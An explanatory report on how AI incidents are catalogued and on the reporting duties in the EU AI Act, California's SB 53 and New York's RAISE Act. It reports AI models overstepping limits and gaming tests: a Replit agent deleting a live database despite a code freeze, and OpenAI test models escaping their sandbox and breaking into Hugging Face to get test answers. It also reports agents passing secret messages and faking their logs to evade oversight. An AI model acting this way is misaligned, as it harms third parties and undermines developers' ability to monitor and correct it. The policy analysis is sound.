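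Some kinds of harm are much more likely than others to be recorded in incident databases. An American chatbot's shocking answer can go viral within hours, but a credit-scoring model that penalizes residents of certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may never make the news, because no victim can afford to sue and no journalist notices the pattern.

Editors' interests also affect which incidents are recorded. Of the 148 entries added from May to July 2026, at least 15 concern Kosovo. Atherton had noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election there and worked backwards through the local press. This preserved events that the international press had mostly missed, but ranking countries by number of entries would have made Kosovo look unusually prone to AI incidents that summer.

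News reports are also a poor source for the causes of incidents. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that public databases usually lack an agent's activity logs and its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons through a task. Investigators may need both to find out why the agent failed.

### Harm, technical failure and risk

The AI Incident Database hosts three main taxonomies, which sort incidents by different things.

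*Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) lists the four elements that CSET's harm-focused taxonomy requires: someone or something that suffered harm, a harmful event or issue, an AI system, and a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. Coders separate tangible harm, meaning observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, and harm that has occurred from harm that may occur. They then choose a type of harm, such as physical injury or financial loss.

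Goals, Methods, and Failures (GMF) classifies incidents by technical cause. Coders record what the system was for, such as recognizing faces, what technology it used, and what went wrong, such as training on unrepresentative data. They mark each label "known" or "potential" depending on how well the evidence supports it, and can attach the passage they relied on. The two levels suit news reports, which rarely establish a technical cause. They also give analysts a range. If biased data is a known cause of 10 incidents and a potential cause of 30 others, the true number among them could be from 10 to 40.

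MIT has two taxonomies. The causal taxonomy records whether a person or an AI caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it arose before or after deployment, with "other" as an option for each. The domain taxonomy divides risks into seven areas, including misinformation, discrimination and malicious use, with 24 subdomains.

### One deleted database, four possible rules

In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a software development platform, reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, after being told repeatedly not to change anything. The case comes from *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), which presents a separate collection of incidents involving AI agents. The table below shows how someone with only this short account might classify the case. The labels are illustrative, and the last column shows the kind of rule each might suggest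 to a regulator.

| Scheme | Plausible labels | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | Tangible harm that occurred: lost data | Companies must report or compensate serious losses |
| GMF | Goal: writing software (known). Technology: language model (known). Failure: poor handling of instructions (potential) | Developers must test whether agents follow instructions |
| MIT | Caused by AI, unintentional, after deployment. Lack of capability or robustness | Developers must show that agents are reliable before release |
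| Agent Incident Registry | The agent acted, the harm was real, nobody attacked it, and it could change a live database | Agents need approval before they delete live data |

All four rules are defensible, but the last is the most direct, because an agent that cannot delete live data without permission will not do so, however badly it misreads its instructions. A coder could mention the agent's access in a description under any scheme, but CSET, GMF and MIT do not make it a main category.

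The MIT labels could also easily have been different. A coder who thought the agent had knowingly overridden its user might choose "AI misalignment" and call the deletion intentional. A regulator would then worry more about the agent's goals than its competence. The logs might show whether that coder was right, but a news report usually won't. A GMF coder can leave the question open by marking the cause as "potential", while MIT's tracker requires its models to assign one subdomain.

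### How reliable are the labels?

The editors of the AI Incident Database have known for years that some incidents are hard to index. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and two taxonomies, and attributed the difficulty to structural ambiguities.

Labels are also incomplete. Sidhu and colleagues report that none of the taxonomies hosted by the AI Incident Database covers all of its incidents, and Krawczyk and colleagues found that most records have only basic details, such as a title, a date and the organization that operated the system. According to the database's *List of taxonomies*, the organizations that contribute taxonomies are responsible for them. MIT's tracker instead has models label every incident, so its figures depend heavily on how accurately the models classify them.

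MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test in which two experts separately coded 10 incidents. Their agreement, on a version of kappa that penalizes large disagreements more, was only 0.31 for severity and 0.56 for risk level under the EU's AI Act. Eight language models coded the same incidents, and four of them did worse than chance on risk level. After the researchers clarified the instructions, one model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched or beat the experts' level of agreement on all five sets of labels.

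That result is weaker than it sounds. Claude Opus 4.6 had itself proposed the clarifications, after the researchers asked it to read the models' reasoning on the same 10 incidents, especially where the models disagreed with the experts. The models also probably had an easier test, because the researchers compared them with the answers the experts had agreed on after discussion, but compared the experts with each other. If two experts each gave the agreed answer 80% of the time and made their mistakes independently, both would give it only 64% of the time. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* found that 35% of incidents would be "high risk" under the EU's law, but this figure is best treated as a rough estimate until MIT completes a larger study it has planned.

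### Counting harm against use

Even if every incident were labelled perfectly, the counts would not show whether AI is becoming more dangerous, because they also rise when more people use AI or more journalists write about it. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the share of incidents involving fraud and manipulation grew each year from 2021 to 2025, while the share involving capability failures shrank. This could reflect better models, more crime or a change in what editors think readers want. The OECD notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

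Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating harm and use separately. An analyst starts with a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. In their example, the analyst asks how many conversations in which Americans seek support about suicide or self-harm include a reply that encourages it or fails to discourage it. They built their estimates mainly from figures published by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

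| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful reply | 60% | 33% |

On these estimates, the number of harmful conversations rose by two-thirds while the rate fell by almost half, so a company and a campaigner could each cite an accurate figure to support opposite claims. The method classes the trend as "mitigating", with a probability of about 59% once the researchers allow for uncertainty.

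The estimates of harm are probably far too high. OpenAI measured how often its models replied badly in "challenging" conversations, and the researchers applied those rates to all conversations about suicide and self-harm. The fall in the rate is more believable, because the same bias affects both years. The researchers' method works less well for deliberate attacks, since criminals don't publish how many people they tried to defraud. Two of their other examples, cyberattacks and deepfake scams, were rated "unclassifiable".

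### A registry for agents

The Agent Incident Registry draws on security advisories, research and court records as well as news. Kumar and colleagues merged duplicates among 602 candidates and kept 487 records, which run from 2022 to September 2026. Each record has a source and a supporting quotation. Coders distinguish between harm that someone suffered and harm that a researcher only showed to be possible.

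Real harm occurred in 179 of the 202 records of attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker, but in only five of the other 285, which are security disclosures and research demonstrations. The overall share with real harm, 38%, therefore depends mainly on how many records of each kind the researchers found.

A single source can shift such a figure considerably. Of the 336 records where a generative AI agent took the action itself, 24% involved real harm. The share rises to 31% without one security website, which supplied 75 of the records, none of which involved real harm. Real harm occurred in 54% of the records for fully autonomous agents and 8% of those for assistants, but the two groups contain very different mixes of disclosures and real events, so Kumar and colleagues rightly decline to treat the gap as an effect of autonomy.

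They also report no measure of agreement between coders. A second person checked every record, but could see the first person's labels.

The registry may be more useful for checking safety tests. InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents, contains only cases that an attacker triggers. The registry has 92 failures that involved no attacker, including cases like Replit's. A company that relied on InjecAgent alone would not have tested for such failures.

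### Keeping the categories up to date

GMF coders have to name the technology, which changes quickly. Sidhu and colleagues warn that a list written before transformers, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other". But adding categories can distort trends. In October 2026 the AI Incident Database expanded its standard labels to cover AI agents and coding assistants, but editors do not have to research old entries to add the new labels. A count of incidents with coding assistants could therefore jump for much the same reason as the FAA's count of runway incursions did in 2008.

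Software can repeat one fault across millions of users, and the databases have no settled way to count such faults. Entry 1585 covers more than 8,000 people whom Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned by mistake. Entry 1546 covers a Google system that reportedly failed to send urgent earthquake warnings to millions. Two delivery robots from different companies crashed into Chicago bus shelters two days apart, and each crash has its own entry. Ranking hazards by number of entries would therefore put crashes into bus shelters above either software failure.

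*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes how reports that did not fit the definition of an incident accumulated over two years. The database now has "issues", for harm that has not yet occurred or come to light. To deal with repetition, it also has "variants", for separate events with the same system and similar causes and harm, and editors can give a whole campaign one entry and a notable event within it another.

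A field for the number of people affected would help more, but it would be hard to fill in. Mengesha and colleagues used a model to estimate how many cases of harm lay behind 12 database entries on chatbots and self-harm in 2025. The estimated total was between 10,014 and 110,025, and two broad stories accounted for nearly all of it.

MIT's domain taxonomy has a different weakness. It began as a list of risks that people had written about, so it has subdomains for AI welfare and competition between developers, which seldom produce an event with a date and a victim. It can also put similar events in different domains. Of the 148 entries added from May to July 2026, 19 concerned errors in court filings, journalism and other formal records, many of them invented citations. A coder could file a lawyer's invented citation under false information, overreliance on AI or lack of capability, which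 are in three separate domains. A judge who wanted to know how often this happens would learn more from Atherton's informal grouping.

### Do officials use the counts?

Journalists and aid organizations use AI incident databases. Booth (2026) wrote in TIME that reports of AI incidents had risen 50% year on year, and the 2026 World Disasters Report used MIT's tracker.

Laws, standards and official guidance that clearly rely on these counts are very hard to find. The closest example is a set of slides on the website of NIST, the US standards agency, which shows the AI Incident Database's records under MIT's categories. According to the slides, most incidents of harm from AI go unreported, and NIST's hosting them does not make them official guidance. The OECD has published guidance, *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025), but Sidhu and colleagues trace only its definition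 of an incident to the same source as AIM's definition.

The people who run the databases have not encouraged officials to rely on the numbers. Atherton and McGregor warn against using counts to compare the safety of different systems without measuring how much people use them, and the OECD says AIM's contents do not represent its official views. Officials can still read entries that describe the same mistake and look for a cheap way to prevent it, as the Joint Commission did with ten deaths from potassium chloride.

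## 2024–2026: What AI laws require companies to report

Journalists rarely learn what happens in AI companies' internal tests, so the public databases miss most of it too. Laws in Europe and the United States now require some companies to report incidents themselves. Most of the legal definitions of an incident cover only events that have already done serious harm, which leaves out nearly everything an airline or a nuclear plant would call a near miss.

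### What counts as an incident?

The OECD's definitions are the broadest, but they are non-binding guidance. The harms that make an event an incident, as quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, include injuries, violations of rights, disruption of critical infrastructure and damage to the environment. A hazard needs only the potential for such harm.

The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" with a similar list but a higher threshold. Harm to health, property or the environment must be serious, and disruption of infrastructure must be serious and irreversible. The Act has no equivalent of the OECD's "hazard" category. Its reporting rule, Article 73, applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants.

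Companies that make the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty under the Act. The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) sets out one way to meet it. Under the code, companies have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of a model's weights (the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds).

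California's law, SB 53, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text, which lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and does harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. One kind is a cyberattack by a model without meaningful human oversight.
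3. Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as amended in 2026, has the same four clauses. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026).

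| Scheme | Must harm have occurred? | Who receives the report | Deadline | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD incident | Yes | Nobody | None | Guidance |
| OECD hazard | No | Nobody | None | Guidance |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Yes | National authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for the rest | Due to apply from August 2026 under the original timetable |
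| EU code of practice | Yes, but a serious cybersecurity breach is enough | The EU's AI Office | As above, plus 5 days for a breach | Voluntary, in use since 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Yes, except under the deception clause | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, amended RAISE Act | Yes, except under the deception clause | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

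In both states, a developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Article 73's status is more complicated than the table shows, because the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the main duties for high-risk systems.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul had proposed giving companies 15 days to report an incident, and requiring a report only once one had definitely happened. Legislators insisted on a 72-hour deadline, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). Under New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), the 72 hours can also start when the developer has enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. This will get some reports in sooner, but it does not add any kinds of event to California's list.

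### An agent enters another company's servers

Suppose a developer tests an AI agent in a closed environment with no internet access. The agent finds a way out, enters another company's servers and copies some files. Staff there notice and shut it out. Nobody gets hurt, and the clean-up costs $200,000.

This is at least a hazard under the OECD's definitions, and probably an incident because the second company suffered a loss. Article 73 would not apply, since the agent is not a high-risk product on the market. A company that had signed the EU code would probably have to tell the AI Office within five days, though it could argue that the breach was too small to count as serious.

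In California, the event does not meet the first clause because nobody tampered with the weights, or the second because the damage is far below $1 billion. The developer did lose control of the agent, but the third clause also requires an injury. The fourth requires deception, and if the agent used a route that its developer had forgotten to block, a lawyer could argue that it had deceived nobody. The developer could then lawfully leave the event unreported, and the same would be true in New York from January 2027.

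Small changes to the story show where California's boundaries lie.

| Change to the event | Must the developer report it under SB 53? |
|---|---|
| The clean-up costs $900 million | No, because this is still under $1 billion |
| The agent disrupts a hospital's computers and one patient is injured | Yes, under the third clause |
| An outsider steals the model's weights but hurts nobody | No |
| The agent forges its activity logs to hide from its developer | Only if this also shows materially increased catastrophic risk |

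The oddest omission is the theft of a model's weights. The thief can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot take the weights back. A report made after the theft has caused an injury does little to prevent injuries.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 an event much like the invented one happened at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of its infrastructure and reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets, and was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' or partners' data. It did not know whose model the system ran on.

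Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. They were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI said it had never intended to release. OpenAI had been testing how well they could hack, with some of their usual safeguards turned off, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. They got out and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. On 28 July OpenAI added that the models had also used four accounts on other companies' services, and that it was notifying the owners.

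The contents page of OpenAI's later technical report lists two earlier events under activity before the incident. In May, agents used internal software in unexpected ways to communicate with one another. In early July, they compromised the same software and caused an outage. The nuclear industry would call these events precursors, because each supplied a step of what followed. SB 53 would not have required the hypothetical developer in the last section to report either event, and it probably did not require OpenAI to do so.

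OpenAI let two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, examine how the models had behaved. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that METR found agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. But the investigators could study only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem, which an air accident investigator would consider among the main questions.

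### Was a legal report due?

Hugging Face said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement and would contact affected parties "as required". OpenAI's statement doesn't mention a regulator or a legal duty to report. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but did not name them.

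At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" of SB 53. He is clearly right about the first three clauses. The fourth is harder to judge, and some press accounts oversimplify it. KQED describes the law as covering only incidents that kill, injure or cause catastrophic harm, which omits the fourth clause. It also says that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, but the exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit deception, and this one was designed to measure hacking.

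Arnold and Llerena examined the clause in July and thought it arguable that the models had used deception, though no public evidence then showed whether they had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's finding about the faked logs, published after Snow spoke, makes deception much easier to establish. It is still unclear whether the event demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena doubted it, because an intrusion with limited costs and no injuries falls far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. Someone could reasonably answer that the law's list of catastrophic risks includes unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade their developer's control, and that these models had done both. The clause gives no way to decide how much extra risk is "material".

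OpenAI may have had to report the incident in Europe, because it has signed the EU code. The code gives signatories five days to report certain breaches, and a break-in at another company appears to be one of them. OpenAI could argue that it didn't have to report because the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype. Neither company's statement mentions the AI Office, though it could have been among the unnamed authorities.

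The public record does not show that any AI law required a report, and the one American agency with a law in force said its law did not require one. California's attorney general has opened an investigation. Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the takeover of a German website in May. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover those events either.

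From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The first summary could list no incidents, even though three leading companies admitted in the preceding year that their models had broken into other people's systems. An official who didn't know how the law defines a critical safety incident might find the empty summary reassuring. The Army's empty file of helicopter hazards near Washington could have reassured officials in the same way.

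### How the definition came to require harm

An earlier version of SB 53's four clauses was broader, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), shows. Unauthorized access to a model's weights counted as an incident whether or not it hurt anyone. Deception of the developer counted whether or not it increased risk. Loss of control counted if it injured someone or damaged "rights in money or property".

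The invented break-in would have been reportable under that version because of the $200,000 clean-up. The intrusion at Hugging Face almost certainly would have been too, since the company had to rebuild compromised machines and hire outside specialists. By September the definition had its present form, and the change determined whether a report was required. In its analysis that month, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed the change among several made "to address opposition concerns" and described it as limiting some categories to incidents that "actually result in harm".

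New York's law changed in a similar way. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version that the legislature first passed, covered the critical failure of technical controls, the escape or theft of a model's weights, and a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user". Sidhu and colleagues describe this version as tied to thresholds of 100 casualties or $1 billion, but events that caused no harm also counted if they gave "demonstrable evidence" of an increased risk of harm on that scale. The test left room for argument, but it did not require a harmless control failure to involve deception, as the 2026 amendments do.

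California's law is also harder to correct than its supporters suggest. Asked about the intrusion, Governor Gavin Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated", and its summary at the signing says the state's technology department will recommend updates every year (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2025). But the law tells the department to review only three definitions, all about which models and companies the law covers. "Critical safety incident" is not one of them, so changing that definition will take a new bill. New York's regulator, by contrast, can write rules to implement that state's law, and from 2028 must include any recommended changes in a yearly report.

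### The case for a narrow duty

A company knows whether someone has died, but it may not know whether an event could have killed 50 people, and two honest engineers could disagree about it. American chemical regulators have failed for years to define a near miss for much the same reason. The uncertainty matters more when mistakes are expensive, and DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) puts New York's penalties for failing to report at $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. It also quotes Hochul's complaint that the original bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

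The number of reports is also a problem, because AI models often misbehave in tests. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent tests a week, and in one of every 1,000 the agent tries something it shouldn't. A rule that covered every attempt would produce 5,200 reports a year from that company alone. England's health service tried to collect reports of every incident, and Macrae complained that it had little capacity left to act on them.

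A broad reporting duty could discourage testing. If a company must report every escape from a test environment to the government, it can file fewer reports by running easier tests. Driverless-car companies had a similar incentive under California's disengagement rule. The Office of Emergency Services defended its law partly by telling Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cyber incident at an AI company.

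These are good arguments against requiring companies to report anything that might have been dangerous, but weaker arguments for requiring reports only when harm has occurred. The most uncertain part of SB 53 is the fourth clause, which a company has to interpret while its engineers are still investigating. Arnold and Llerena point out that this clause requires a company to have information that the report itself is meant to produce.

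### Near misses that a company could identify

A law can define reportable incidents precisely without requiring that anyone be hurt. European aviation law lists the events that pilots and others must report, and officials later judge how dangerous each one was. American nuclear plants must report operating outside their permitted limits, even if nothing goes wrong as a result.

An AI law could do the same with an event such as "a model gained access to a network, account or file that its developer had blocked". An engineer could usually establish this from the logs, without deciding whether the model meant to deceive anyone. This rule would have covered the invented break-in, the intrusion at Hugging Face and probably the compromised software in early July, but not the many attempts that failed. If one in 100,000 of the invented company's tests got past a control, the company would file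 52 reports a year instead of 5,200.

Leaving failed attempts out of reports can hide a warning sign, because a safeguard that stops 100 attempts a week may be about to fail. Companies could adopt the oil industry's solution by reporting successful breaches and counting failed attempts internally, as plants do with Tier 3 events.

Arnold and Llerena would instead base the reporting duty on how much a report is likely to teach the government or the public. They suggest including unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. They would allow more time for reports that need no urgent response, and would let an agency narrow the list as it learned which events were routine. Whether behaviour is "unexpected" is also a matter of opinion, and a company that expects its models to misbehave could report less than one that doesn't. Their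 proposal depends heavily on the agency having the power to write more specific rules, which California's agency does not have.

In August 2026, OpenAI made a narrower request, asking California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and expose its confidential information. The word "could" means the rule would cover some near misses. But the proposal concerns harm to third parties, so it might not cover cases where agents compromised only OpenAI's own software, as they did in early July. Hugging Face's chief executive had already called for AI companies to disclose such hacks. OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, and Politico reported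 that it might be too late for that year.

Even a well-written reporting requirement depends on someone noticing the incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud-based generative AI services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A company with poor monitoring would have less to report than a careful one, and a regulator would need to inspect their monitoring to tell the two apart.

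### Who should receive the reports?

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, compared reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that systems are rarely built both for learning from incidents and for holding companies responsible for them, because the two aims often require opposite designs.

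That conflict is why pilots send their reports to NASA rather than the FAA. The American AI laws separate the two aims much less clearly. New York's Department of Financial Services will receive the reports and write the rules, but it can pass reports to the state attorney general, who can sue for penalties. In California, the Office of Emergency Services can also pass reports to other agencies, and the attorney general enforces the law. Both states' reporting provisions keep the reports out of public records but offer no immunity for what a report reveals.

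That is defensible for a catastrophe, after which few people would want the company protected, but it works badly for near misses. A developer that voluntarily reported an escape nobody else had noticed would give a potential opponent in court a written account of its own failure.

Giving AI developers the same full immunity as pilots would go too far, though. A pilot who reports a mistake is an individual who could lose their licence, and usually nobody else has suffered, whereas an AI developer is a company that chose how to run its tests, and the owner of the servers may want compensation. A more limited protection seems easier to justify. If a company promptly reports a harmless event, the state could agree not to use the report as evidence for a fine. Victims could still sue, and regulators could still investigate by other means.

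Engineers could also report as individuals, as pilots do. SB 53 protects employees who warn of danger only if their work involves critical safety incidents, and mainly when they have reason to believe the danger is specific and substantial. An engineer who sees something odd in a test log would often be unsure whether it points to such a danger. A confidential channel run by a body with no power to punish would suit such reports better.

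Several reporting channels can operate at once. Writing for CSET in 2024, Ren Bin Lee Dixon and Heather Frase proposed a hybrid system that combines mandatory reports of serious incidents, voluntary reports of others, and reports from the public. Wei and Heim describe it as a "federated" arrangement, in which government, industry and non-profit bodies keep separate systems but follow one standard. Sidhu and colleagues note that Dixon and Frase count near misses as incidents in their later work on mandatory reporting.

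Wei and Heim's strongest evidence for using several reporting channels comes from collisions between aircraft and wildlife. One study estimated that the FAA's systems captured 91% of these collisions. Most reports came through one main system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added details to another 7% that others had filed.

The events of July 2026 followed the same pattern. Hugging Face had a detailed record of the attack but did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI knew that its models had been misbehaving but took days to connect this with the intrusion. A body that received confidential reports from both companies might have made the connection sooner. SB 53 lets members of the public report incidents to the state, so Hugging Face could have filed a report, but only if the event met the same definition.

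### What happens after a report

A report under SB 53 must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use of a model. This keeps the burden on companies low, but such a report would leave out most of what Arnold and Llerena say outsiders needed to know about the July intrusion, such as how secure the test environment was, what instructions the models had, how long the company took to notice, and whether there had been earlier warnings.

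Every three months, large developers must also send California a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries could reveal a near miss that was not a critical safety incident, but they cover only what the company chose to assess. Arnold and Llerena warn that such a duty, without minimum standards for the assessment, gives companies an incentive to look less closely.

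They would give agencies the power to investigate, so that the public would not have to depend on companies inviting researchers in. They would also have agencies share more of the information they receive with each other. A state office may have nobody who can judge whether a new hacking method threatens national security, while the federal government does. The EU's AI Act already lets authorities share confidential information with regulators in other countries under suitable agreements.

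### Washington

Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by September 2026, when Mission Local described the intrusion's aftermath. Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, calling for "mandatory disclosure of security incidents" and regular independent testing. A law with that wording would cover the break-in at Hugging Face, but it might not cover a model that lied to its developer without breaking into anything, which SB 53 tries to address. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wants a national law with mandatory safety standards and expects one in early 2027 at the soonest.

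Federal action could replace or end state reporting. Both California and New York let a developer follow a federal reporting standard instead, if the state finds it at least as strict. But President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and the law firm DWT thinks the California and New York laws could be prime targets. If the states lost and Congress did not replace their laws, American officials would no longer receive even the few reports that current definitions require.

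### The rules each definition could support

An official who wants to require stronger barriers around AI models during testing needs records of models getting past the existing ones. Article 73 will not produce those records, because it covers harm from high-risk products in use. Its reports could support recalls or stricter checks on AI in hospitals and recruitment, but they would make testing inside AI companies look safe because they would contain nothing about it.

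Reports under SB 53's first three clauses are unlikely to support any rule that the public would not already be demanding, because an event such as an AI system killing 50 people would be known without a confidential report. The deception clause could be more useful. If several companies reported that models had altered their own logs, regulators would have good grounds to require logs that a model cannot change. But companies would have to read the clause broadly, and the state's response to the July intrusion gives them little reason to do so.

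The EU code's breach clause and OpenAI's proposal would draw attention to attacks on other companies. The obvious rules to address these attacks would cover how developers isolate models when testing their hacking ability, and how quickly developers must warn a victim. A duty to report when a model gains access despite a block could support those rules and also a requirement to stop a series of tests after the first breach. That requirement might have mattered in July, because OpenAI's agents had compromised the company's software before they reached Hugging Face.

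Counts of escapes, like other incident counts, would need a denominator. A law that collected them would also have to require companies to report the number of test runs and some measure of how capable the models were and how much pressure the tests put on them. None of the definitions in force requires any of this information.
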